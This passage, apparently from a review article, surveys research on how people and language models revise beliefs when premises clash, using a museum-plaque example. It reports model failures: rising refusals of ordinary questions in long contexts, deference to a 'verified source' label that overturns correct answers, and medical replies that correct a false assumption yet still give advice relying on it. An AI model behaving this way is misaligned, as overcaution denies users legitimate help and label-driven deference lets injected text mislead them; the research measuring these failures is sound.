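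In another task, the same participants also learned that the helium was not liquid and had to judge whether this was consistent with the two statements. If they noticed that it wasn't, they rated which statement they believed more. Now 17 favored the rule, 9 the fact, and 6 neither. A second experiment with 32 new participants again found a preference for the rule, which was stronger when they had to explain their choice.

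So after working through a contradiction, people can keep the statement that seems less believable on its own. Hasson and Johnson-Laird's explanation is that people imagine the possibilities a rule describes and compare them with the news. "If p then q" makes people think first of a case where p and q are both true. News that p is true matches this case, but news that q is false doesn't, so people tend to blame the rule when they learn that q is false. As this account predicts, changing q to "not q" in the rule reversed the pattern.

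The order of the statements also mattered. Participants who did the three-statement task first favored the rule more when it came before the fact. When they could infer q from the two statements, they favored whichever came first. Order is no reason to believe one statement over another, and Hasson and Johnson-Laird note that its effect is a problem for theories in which people maintain consistency by rational principles.

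The studies also differed in what they asked, which makes the contrast between them harder to interpret. Elio and Pelletier asked people to choose a new set of beliefs, while Hasson and Johnson-Laird asked which of two statements was more believable. Still, the contrast suggests that employees may be quicker to look for an exception to the rule about founders when a chatbot points out the contradiction than when they find it themselves, even if a wrong date is the better explanation.

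### Models and the postulates

*AGM-Bench*, a 2026 benchmark, uses 2,400 synthetic scenarios to measure how well models follow the AGM postulates for belief revision. All seven leading models tested usually accepted the new sentence, as the Success postulate requires, and kept their beliefs consistent. But they systematically violated Inclusion, under which an agent adds only the new sentence and what follows from it and the old beliefs. They also violated Preservation, under which an agent keeps the beliefs that the new sentence doesn't affect.

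Suppose a model has accepted that Ruiz founded the museum in 1935, and the employee adds that the museum stands on the harbor. The model violates Inclusion if it also concludes that Ruiz was a sailor, and Preservation if it drops her date of death. Some papers, such as *Revisable Justified Belief* (2015), use "Preservation" as another name for Vacuity, which requires an agent to keep all its beliefs when new information contradicts none of them. *AGM-Bench* scores Preservation and Vacuity separately.

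Inclusion also fails to measure minimal change when premises clash. *System of Spheres-based Two Level Credibility-limited Revisions* (2023) states the postulate as K ∗ p ⊆ K + p. If p contradicts K, then K + p contains every sentence, so any result satisfies the postulate. The benchmark treats Inclusion as a test of minimal change, so it requires more than the formula does in such cases.

The high scores on Success are not a strength when the new claim is false. A model that accepted every new claim would satisfy Success every time. A high Success score therefore needs to be paired with a test in which the right response is to reject the new claim.

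*AGM-Bench* also tests repeated revision, using postulates that Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed for it. One of them covers news that becomes more specific. If the employee says that the museum opened in the 1930s and later says 1935, the system should end up with the same beliefs as if it had heard only 1935. Under repeated revision, the models kept information that the scenario had retracted and dropped beliefs that the news didn't affect. In the plaque example, a model would keep using 1950 after the employee had withdrawn it and drop the founder's name for no reason. The reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, did better than ordinary chat models on a single revision but got worse faster as revisions accumulated.

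### When the support goes but the conclusion stands

Withdrawing a premise is a contraction, and the hard part is keeping whatever still has other support. If the employee withdraws the 1950 date but a banner from 2025 read "75 years", T should stay. In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) tested this on ten open-weight (downloadable) models with 4 to 32 billion parameters.

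In their simplest task, the model has to choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody does, the one with the highest score. In one case, A has 7 points, B has 9, C has 5, and B has priority. The model answers B. The user then withdraws the statement that B has priority and asks again. The answer should still be B, because B also has the highest score. In a matching case, another candidate has the highest score, and the answer should change. The team adapted three existing collections in the same way. bAbI involves tracking events over time, and FOLIO and ProofWriter involve logical inference. The table gives average accuracy before and after the withdrawal, with and without a brief written chain of reasoning.

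| Task | Before | Should stay | Should change | Should stay, with reasoning | Should change, with reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing a candidate | 100% | 47% | 93% | 75% | 92% |
| bAbI | 76% | 65% | 56% | 80% | 80% |
| FOLIO | 63% | 31% | 81% | 54% | 81% |
| ProofWriter | 53% | 29% | 42% | 41% | 58% |

The first row is the clearest because every model started with the right answer. Withdrawing B's priority made them abandon B more than half the time, although they only had to compare three numbers. In some of the written reasoning, the model seems to have treated the withdrawal as a disqualification and compared only the other two candidates. In AGM's terms, it confused contraction by "B has priority" with the much stronger information that B can't be chosen.

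The other tasks are harder to interpret because the models got many of the original answers wrong too. The averages also hide large differences between models. On the candidate task, Llama-3.1-8B kept the right answer 91% of the time and Qwen3-14B only 17%.

Instructions helped very little. Telling models to review the remaining evidence raised accuracy on the answers that should stay the same by an average of 3.2 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for a general request to be accurate. Fine-tuning on a task raised accuracy on that task by an average of 32 to 53 points, but training on the candidate task raised accuracy on the other three by only 2 to 6 points. The models may have learned the patterns of a particular puzzle, and Park and colleagues leave open whether the models learned to reassess evidence in general.

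This is a reason for designers to store the links between claims outside the model, as Doyle's truth maintenance system does. A program that has recorded two justifications for T doesn't have to find the banner again when the employee withdraws the founding date.

### Contradictions across related questions

A model can also contradict itself even when no one has withdrawn anything. The employee might ask in one message whether Ruiz could have attended the opening and in another how old the museum was when she died, and get answers that can't both be true. For *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026) built 390 case files on topics such as scheduling, access rights and diagnosis, with sets of about five related questions on each. For every question, the model must decide whether the case file proves a statement, refutes it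 or leaves it open.

The method turns each answer into a logical formula and uses a solver to check whether all the answers so far can be true together with the case file. If they can't, the solver returns a set of clashing answers, and the model gets up to two attempts to repair them. The model first tries to change or weaken its newest answer and withdraws earlier ones only if that fails. The table shows how often a whole set of answers was consistent.

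| Model | Plain answers | Step-by-step reasoning | Majority of 20 answers | Solver check | Check and repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 56% | 60% | 63% | 88% | 94% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 52% | 56% | 60% | 85% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 55% | 59% | 62% | 86% | 92% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50% | 54% | 57% | 83% | 90% |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 46% | 50% | 53% | 80% | 88% |

Taking the majority of 20 answers to each question gave the highest accuracy, 86% for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 80% for plain answers and 85% for check and repair. But it barely reduced contradictions, because each question was voted on separately. Check and repair was also faster, taking about 1.5 times as long as plain answers, compared with 2.75 times for the majority vote.

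Some of the gain in consistency is expected, since the method optimizes the same property that the test measures. The gain in accuracy, four or five points for every model, is better evidence that the repairs were sensible. The exact figures are less certain. In a second set of results for DeepSeek-R1, consistency rises from 62% to 97%, but accuracy rises only from 68% to 71%. If the scores come only from the tenth of the case files that the team set aside for testing, they are based on about 39 files.

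Changing the newest answer first is the opposite of AGM's Success postulate and resembles the way semi-revision settles ties. It is a reasonable default when the earlier answers have already passed the check, but it can leave an early mistake in place. In an example from Salla and colleagues, a model first answers that two meetings can overlap and later that no overlap exceeds the room's capacity, although these two meetings together would. The first answer was wrong, and the method had to go back and change it. Letting the method withdraw earlier answers raised consistency only slightly on average, from 89% to 91%.

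The case file is always assumed to be true in these tests, so the solver keeps the user's premises and revises the model's answers. This doesn't help when the user's own premises contradict one another, as D, R and L do (the founding in 1950, Ruiz as founder, her death in 1941).

### Losing track of what was agreed

Suppose the system and the employee agree on 1935, and three messages later the system writes a plaque with 1950 on it. The agreed premises are still consistent with each other, so a solver that checks only those premises finds no error. Kawada (2026), in *Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning*, calls this satisfiable drift, because the premises can still be satisfied but the answer violates them. In Kawada's example, a scheduling assistant confirms that Bob is not scheduled for Tuesday and later puts him there.

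The test has 816 problems about logic grids, schedules and seating plans. Each lasts four to ten turns, and every turn adds one to three constraints. A correct answer must satisfy every constraint given so far. Kawada compared a repair method with plain answers, step-by-step reasoning and a written list of constraints in the prompt. The repair method checks both the list and the answer and gives the model up to two more attempts. If the list is contradictory, the model also receives a minimal conflict.

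| Model | Plain answers | Best method without repair | With repair | Drift among remaining errors | Contradictory lists found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 28.2% | 28.2% | 30.0% | 100.0% | 1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 28.9% | 31.4% | 38.2% | 98.1% | 212 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 51.8% | 53.7% | 68.7% | 99.9% | 2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 52.1% | 54.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% | 4 |

Repair helped every model, but almost all the remaining errors were drift. Accuracy also fell steeply as constraints accumulated. Even with repair, gpt-oss-120b fell from 93% on the first turn to 40% on the tenth, and Qwen3-8B fell from 72% to 6%.

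The problems never contain contradictory constraints, so a list could become contradictory only if the model recorded a constraint wrongly. Contradictions were therefore bound to be rare, and the result that drift outweighs contradiction can't show how often models go wrong when the user's own premises clash. It does show that finding the clash isn't enough, since a system can settle on a consistent list and still write an answer that departs from it.

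The last column shows that the minimal conflicts can't explain much of the improvement. The method supplied them only when the list was contradictory, which happened twice for gpt-oss-20b in thousands of turns, yet that model gained 15 points over the best method without repair. Most of the gain must have come from telling the model that its answer broke the list and letting it try again. Even then, the models usually failed to recover. After an answer that broke the list, Qwen3-8B ended up with a correct one only 4% of the time and gpt-oss-20b 33% of the time. Kawada suggests telling the model exactly which constraints its answer violates.

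Drift is partly the same failure as the contradictions that Salla and colleagues measured. Salla's team adds each of the model's answers to the list, so an answer that conflicts with earlier commitments makes the list contradictory. Kawada keeps answers off the list, so the list stays consistent and the same mistake counts as drift. A system that writes plaques could use either method, as long as it compares the finished text with the agreed premises.

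### Who vouches for a premise, and where it stands

When a model chooses between two claims, the wording around them can determine which one it accepts. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) asked eight models trivia questions, then repeated the questions with a note such as "According to the verified source, the answer is", followed by a wrong answer. In every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, the note overturned 45% to 88% of the answers that had been correct without it. The affected models included the other two closed models, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, so the weakness isn't limited to small models.

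In another version, a user who claimed to be an expert endorsed the same wrong answer. Most models followed the source more than the user. On 512 questions, GPT-OSS-20B preferred the wrong answer 75% of the time when a source endorsed it and 25% when a user did. For OLMo-3.1-32B, the rates were 69% and 35%, and for Qwen3.5-27B, 72% and 52%. In all five open-weight models, a hedged suggestion had the weakest effect and a "verified" source the strongest.

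Deference to sources and deference to users seem to be partly separate inside the models. Kumar and Chopra compared a model's internal activity with and without each kind of note, and found one direction in that activity for sources and another for users. Removing the source direction from Qwen3.5 cut its agreement with wrong sources by 70 points and with wrong users by 17. Removing the user direction cut agreement with wrong users by 42 points and with wrong sources by 11. Training a model not to flatter users may therefore leave it just as likely to accept a document's claims.

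A sensible ranking of premises should prefer better sources, so a founding deed should outrank an employee's memory. But the models in this experiment were given only the word "verified", and it outweighed answers they already had right. If the employee wrote that a verified register gives 1950, a model might keep D because of that word alone. It would have even less information to weigh against the claim than in the trivia test, because it has no information about Ana Ruiz. A system that ranks premises by source should record whether it has the deed itself or only a report of it.

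There is less evidence on whether a premise's position in the text affects which one a model gives up. In the PCBench example about a library's German books, a model explicitly chose the later of two contradictory percentages because it came later, but one answer can't establish a pattern. Kawada cites work by Nelson Liu and colleagues showing that how well models use information in a long text depends on where it appears, but choosing between two premises in a short request is a different task. A direct test would present the museum's premises in different orders and count how often the model gives up each one. Without such a test, a designer can at least shuffle the premises, run the choice several times and distrust any repair that changes with the order.

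Psychologists began by asking whether people give up the rule or the fact. The studies by Park, Salla, Kawada and Kumar, with their colleagues, don't answer this for language models either, because they never make a model choose between the two. Scoring answers by the AGM postulates wouldn't reveal a preference, because an agent can satisfy all of them whichever it gives up. The closest evidence is another PCBench example, in which DeepSeek-R1 kept the general statement that a skein of yarn has 364 yards and dropped the claim that Mariah used a quarter of a skein. Gärdenfors would recommend that choice, and most of Elio and Pelletier's participants would not have made it, but it is only one answer to one problem.

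## Answering after a premise has been rejected

Suppose the system has rejected W (the war ending in 1941) and suspects D (the founding in 1950), because giving up D alone makes the other premises consistent. The employee still needs the plaque, so the system has to decide what to correct, what to ask and what to write in the meantime.

### Four ways to reply

It has four main options:

- It can correct the premise and answer the repaired request, by saying that 1950 looks wrong and writing a plaque for 1935.
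- It can answer under each surviving repair, with one plaque for 1935, one for 1950 without a founder, and one for 1950 without a date of death.
- It can ask the employee which year is right.
- It can decline to write a plaque.

*The Architecture of a Cooperative Respondent*, a project on question-answering systems, notes that in transcripts of natural dialogue, a single helpful reply often answers the question, points out a misconception and suggests an alternative.

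Correcting the premise and then answering works for W because the system has the right date. It works for D only if 1935 is much more likely than the alternatives or a mistake would be easy to undo.

Answering under each repair works when there are few repairs and the answers are short. A model could answer the contradictory yarn problem with three totals, one for each premise that might be wrong. Databases do something similar when they offer maximal succeeding subqueries, the largest parts of a failed query that still return something. But an employee given three versions of a plaque would still have to choose one, and a long document could have a thousand repairs. Sometimes every repair gives the same answer. If the employee had asked only whether the museum was open in 1960, the system could say yes without choosing a repair, because the founding year is 1935 under one repair and 1950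 under the other two.

Declining makes sense when no answer could be right or any answer would be dangerous. It's a poor response to the museum request, since a plaque can leave out the doubtful parts. Models sometimes decline anyway. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) tested questions with false premises in increasingly long contexts. Claude Haiku refused 0% of them at 2,000 tokens, 14% at 16,000 and 90% at 128,000. Gemini Flash refused almost none up to 64,000 tokens and 35% at 256,000. The models didn't accept the false premises more often as the context grew, so a test that measured only acceptance would have missed the rise in refusals.

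### When a question is worth asking

*When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) recounts that in 2000 Paek and Horvitz treated the choice between acting and asking as a decision under uncertainty. The system assigns a probability to each thing the user might mean and picks the option with the highest expected utility. Asking takes the user's time, which lowers its expected utility.

Let λ be the cost of a question, C the cost of a wrong plaque and q the probability that the system's best guess is wrong. If the employee's answer would settle the matter, asking is better than guessing whenever

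λ < qC.

The probabilities used earlier were 0.8 for D (founding in 1950), 0.95 for R (Ruiz as founder), and 0.9 each for L (her death in 1941) and A (the 40th anniversary in 1975). Given that these premises clash, a plaque with Ruiz and 1935 has about an 81% chance of being right. The chance of error, q, is therefore 0.19, and asking is better if a wrong plaque would be more than about five times as bad as asking a question. If D starts at 0.99 instead, the best guess is Ruiz and 1950, but it is wrong 61% of the time, so asking is better once a mistake is more than 1.6 times as bad as asking.

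The system can also draft the likeliest plaque on the condition that the employee confirms the year. If the employee reads the condition, a wrong draft costs only one more message. If they overlook it, the wrong year goes on the wall. With u as the probability that they overlook it, the expected cost of the draft is

q × (uC + (1 − u)λ).

For a bronze plaque, where a mistake might be as bad as asking a thousand questions, the draft is better than asking only if the employee overlooks fewer than about one condition in 240. For a slide, where a mistake might be as bad as asking twenty questions, the threshold is about one in five. A designer can lower this rate, u, by leaving a gap in the draft for the doubtful year, since nobody is likely to have a plaque cast with an empty bracket in it.

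*Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) compared people with language models and found that people seldom asked about ambiguous wording. When they did ask, they had often already acted and wanted to check that they had done the right thing, a strategy the models didn't use. The comparison didn't measure whether asking more questions would have helped.

Models often fail to ask for clarification when they should. In an example from *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026), a user asks for a company's operating loss carryforward, and the table has figures for both 2018 and 2019. Models often choose one year without mentioning the other. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models can recognize an ambiguous question when asked to judge it, but rarely ask for clarification when answering it. Giving them retrieved documents made them even less likely to ask. *AgentAbstain*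 (2026) describes a test in which agents tended to invent missing details instead of asking for them, and another in which ten models asked too little, especially late in a conversation.

OpenAI (2025) tells its models, in the October 2025 version of their rules, to identify which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants and to ask questions where appropriate. Its example is a user who says "clean up my desktop" and loses all their files. By this standard, the system should ask about the founding year, because the text of the plaque depends on it, but does not need to ask when the war ended.

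The choice of question also matters. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* trains a model by rewarding each question by how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer. For the museum, a question about 1950 would score higher than one about Ruiz's death, because D would still contradict A even if the employee confirmed that she died in 1941.

### Correcting what the question assumes

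The idea that a computer should correct its user dates back at least to Kaplan's 1978 paper *Indirect Responses to Loaded Questions*. Kaplan imagined someone asking a database which students had failed a course in the spring of 1977. The database returns an empty list. The user asks whether anyone failed, and it answers no. The user asks how many passed, and it answers zero. The user then asks whether the course was given that term, and it answers no. Every answer was true, but the user needed four questions to learn that the course wasn't given, which Kaplan calls stonewalling.

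Kaplan explains the problem by appealing to a convention of conversation that someone who asks a question should leave more than one answer open. Suppose a customer asks which departments that sell knives also sell blade sharpeners. A customer who knew that no department sold knives would already know the answer, so the question shows that they think some department does. "None" is true, but it confirms the mistake by failing to correct it. The cooperative reply, which Kaplan calls a corrective indirect response, is that no departments sell knives.

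This rule covers more than presuppositions. "Did Sandy pass the prelims?" can be truthfully answered "no" even if Sandy never took them. Kaplan would still correct the assumption that Sandy took them, because someone who knew Sandy hadn't would have had no reason to ask.

Kaplan's program, CO-OP, turned a question into a graph of sets joined by relations. "Which students got Fs in linguistics courses?" has four sets: students, Fs, linguistics and courses. The program was built on the assumption that the user expected every connected part of the graph to have members. It tested the parts only when the whole query returned nothing, so it did no extra work for questions that succeeded. If the database had no linguistics courses, several parts would fail, including "Fs in linguistics courses" and "linguistics courses". CO-OP reported the smallest failing part because that assumption blocks the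 question. Godfrey later studied the same idea as the minimal failing subquery.

Later work on language models kept this rule. *CREPE* follows Kaplan in treating the denial of the false presupposition as the right reply to a question that contains one. Kim and colleagues tested whether people prefer such replies, using 100 questions that had no answer because a presupposition failed. One asked where to buy a Japanese dwarf flying squirrel. Five raters compared four kinds of reply:

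- a bare statement that the question is unanswerable
- the same statement with the reason that the system couldn't verify that anyone sells these squirrels
- the same statement with a random sentence from a related article as the reason
- an answer from a system that searched all of Wikipedia

The raters preferred the reply that named the failed presupposition to each of the others, and by a wide margin to the bare statement. They preferred it even to the reply that gave an irrelevant reason, so length alone doesn't explain the preference. But every question had a failed presupposition, so the study can't show how users react when a system objects to a true one.

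### When a listener lets a claim pass

Linguists see accommodation as an ordinary and often harmless part of conversation. *What is Presupposition Accommodation, Again?* (von Fintel, 2006) starts from the common ground, everything the participants take for granted. Someone who arrives late might say that they had to take their daughter to the doctor. Listeners who didn't know about the daughter quietly add her to the common ground, and the conversation continues. The philosopher David Lewis named this process and described it as a rule that if a remark needs a presupposition that isn't yet in place, the presupposition comes into existence, within certain limits.

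Von Fintel describes two situations in which listeners go along with a new presupposition. They may have no view on it, assume that the speaker knows, and trust the speaker to be truthful. Or the presupposition may be irrelevant to them, and they would rather keep the conversation smooth than argue. Benbaji-Elhadad and Doron note in *How is presupposition accommodation constrained, again?* that surprising or controversial claims meet more resistance.

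The museum request contains both situations. The system has no information about the museum and the employee probably does, so the system should accept that the museum had a 40th anniversary. It has no such reason to accept W, because it has information about when the war ended. There is still a risk that it will let W pass as irrelevant, since the plaque needn't mention the war.

*Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß, 2025) gives an example in which Peter asks Mary how old the king of France is. If Mary says that France has no king, she threatens Peter's face, the positive image of himself that he wants to keep up. If she says 65, Peter will conclude that she also believes France has a king. Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß think that a model should say so when it can't verify a presupposition, even if it doesn't know that the presupposition is false.

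This rule is stricter than von Fintel's account, and too strict for the museum, where it would cause the same false alarms as the checkers that rejected whatever they couldn't prove. Lachenmaier and colleagues tested questions about the positions of German political parties, which an ordinary voter can easily get wrong. An employee is likely to know more about their own museum, so the system needs to raise only the unverified premises that are in a conflict.

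Yablo argues in *Non-Catastrophic Presupposition Failure* that some false presuppositions do no damage. He quotes Robert Stalnaker's example of people debating whether to vote for Daniels or O'Leary for president, wrongly assuming that the two are the candidates. The mistake makes the debate a waste of time if they want to decide how to vote, but it hardly matters if they want to compare the two people's characters. Yablo also describes an intermediate case, in which a remark still makes a definite claim but the speaker's evidence for it was the false presupposition.

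W may be such a case. The employee's sentence still gives a definite year for Ruiz's death, but if they worked out that year from the end of the war, W was their evidence for L. The system should therefore correct W even though the plaque won't mention the war.

The answer can ignore smaller slips. When a user asked CO-OP for "the contact" at NASA headquarters, the program listed the contact for each project without pointing out the mistake. The museum employee writes that "we" marked the anniversary in 1975, possibly before the employee was born, and no sensible reply would mention that.

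### Correcting a premise and then answering anyway

In the MedRedFlag test, models often corrected a false assumption and then gave advice that relied on it. Sambara and colleagues used GPT-5 to select the questions from Reddit posts dating from 2013 to 2022. A physician who reviewed samples of the results found that only 7 of 300 selected exchanges didn't belong and only 1 of 60 rejected ones should have been included.

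The team tested five models on 100 of the 1,103 questions, which contained 169 false assumptions. It measured two things:

- *Addressed* means that the reply explicitly corrected a false assumption. The main score counts a reply if it corrected at least one, so that a model isn't penalized for concentrating on the most important.
- *Accommodated* means that the reply gave the patient what the false assumption led them to ask for. Physicians wrote a yes-or-no test for each question. For the woman with diabetes who wants to remove a splinter from her red toe, the test is whether the reply recommends ways to remove it.

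GPT-5 scored the replies and agreed with two physicians 93% of the time on both measures. Using Claude Opus 4.5 as the scorer instead changed the results by less than four points on average. The last column of the table shows how often models accommodated a false assumption after the team gave them the full list of false assumptions.

| Model | Corrected at least one | Share of the 169 assumptions corrected | Accommodated | Accommodated, given the list |
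| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 88% | 87% | 73% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78% | 71% | 60% | 33% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50% | 38% | 74% | 39% |
| MedGemma-27B | 71% | 67% | 74% | 40% |
| Qwen-3-32B | 72% | – | 80% | 49% |

The first two columns differ most for the models that tend to stop after one correction. The second column is a share of assumptions, so it doesn't show how many replies corrected everything, but we can work out a minimum. GPT-5 missed 22 assumptions, which were in at most 22 questions, so it corrected every assumption in at least 78 of the 100 questions. Claude Opus 4.5 missed 49, so it corrected every assumption in at least 51.

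The two measures also overlap. GPT-5 corrected something in 88 replies and accommodated something in 73, so it must have done both in at least 61. Claude Opus 4.5 must have done both in at least 38. The physicians found that the advice often obscured the correction. In 3 of 10 GPT-5 replies they examined, the correction took up 5% of the text or less.

Giving the models the list of false assumptions meant they no longer had to find them. GPT-5 then corrected at least one in every reply and Claude Opus 4.5 in 99%, but they still accommodated false assumptions 60% and 33% of the time, respectively. So the models often detected the problem but answered anyway. The prompt may be partly responsible, because it only told the models to respond with the false assumptions in mind and didn't tell them to withhold the advice the patient wanted. A more explicit instruction might have worked better.

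Two other methods were less effective. Asking the model to list the false assumptions before answering barely affected GPT-5, which accommodated them 72% of the time, but reduced Llama's rate from 74% to 52%. Giving the models retrieved medical texts reduced accommodation in all five but also made them less likely to correct anything. GPT-5's correction rate fell from 88% to 75%.

The tests of DEDUCE also suggest that a model needs to plan its reply even when it has a list of errors. When Wang, Sun and colleagues removed the planning stage from Llama-3.1-8B, its accuracy on their questions fell from 70% to 45%. When they kept the planning but removed the summary of detected errors, accuracy fell only to 66%, perhaps because the planning roles could find many of the errors themselves.

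MedRedFlag contains only questions that a clinician chose not to answer as asked, so a direct answer usually counts as a failure. That standard would be wrong for a plaque request, because the employee should still get the plaque. The test also doesn't measure how often models redirect patients who don't need it, though in a small check, GPT-5 redirected none of 50 patients whose questions clinicians had answered directly.

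### Which falsehood to mention first

When a request contains several falsehoods, the order in which the reply corrects them affects which ones the user notices. In MedRedFlag, clinicians dealt with urgent danger first, and the patient's own question might have to wait. In one invented example, a 52-year-old man with bleeding, constipation and fatigue assumes he has a hemorrhoid and asks how to treat it. He needs an examination for cancer, so the reply should start with that. Only 3 of the 100 questions were urgent, while 81 involved correcting or reframing a premise.

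If nothing is dangerous, Kaplan's principle is a good guide, and the reply should start with the assumption that blocks the answer. For the museum this is D, because the system can't fill in the founding year without settling it. D also explains the most. Giving it up removes both conflicts and T (the 75th birthday in 2025), so the reply needn't correct T separately.

The reply should correct W later because W barely affects the plaque, even though it is the only premise the system knows to be false. Opening with the date of the war might make the employee think it was the main problem. Similarly, if a request has five or six errors, a long list of equally prominent corrections could hide the one that matters.

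These principles can conflict. In the hemorrhoid example, the man's mistaken diagnosis explains the rest of his question, but the reply should still start by urging him to see a doctor soon, because he might stop reading after the first line.

The system should also word D and W differently. It can state that the war ended in 1945, but it only suspects that 1950 is wrong, so it should raise that as a question. A question is also less embarrassing for the employee, who may then find the mistake themselves.

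### Two replies to the museum request

A system that decides to ask could write:

> Before I write the plaque, could you check that the museum was founded in 1950? If you marked its 40th anniversary in 1975, it would have opened in 1935. Ana Ruiz also couldn't have founded it in 1950 if she died in 1941, unless it was set up through her will. A founding deed or a program from the 1975 celebration would probably settle it. Also, the Second World War ended in 1945, not 1941. If you meant that she died the year the war ended, that's still before 1950.

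A system that decides to draft could write:

> This draft assumes the museum opened in 1935: **"Ana Ruiz founded this museum in 1935. It turned 90 in 2025."** I'd check the year before using it, because the 1950 you gave doesn't fit with a 40th anniversary in 1975 or with Ruiz's death in 1941. If your records confirm 1950, the anniversary must be wrong, and so must something about Ruiz, unless she left the museum in her will. I left out the date of her death because the Second World War ended in 1945, not 1941, and I'm not sure which year you meant. She couldn't have founded a museum in 1950 in either case.

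The draft puts the condition above the plaque text because the employee may copy the text and ignore the rest. It also uses only the year 1935, which avoids the mistake described in MedRedFlag of correcting a claim and then relying on it.

The draft would score higher than asking the museum on the scale Wang, Sun and colleagues use to grade replies. The scale gives 5 points to a reply that corrects the errors and answers accurately, but only 4 to one that corrects most of the errors without answering properly. This makes sense for their questions, which have known answers, but it would penalize a system for asking about a founding year that only the museum can confirm. For text in bronze, asking is better unless the draft leaves a gap for the year.
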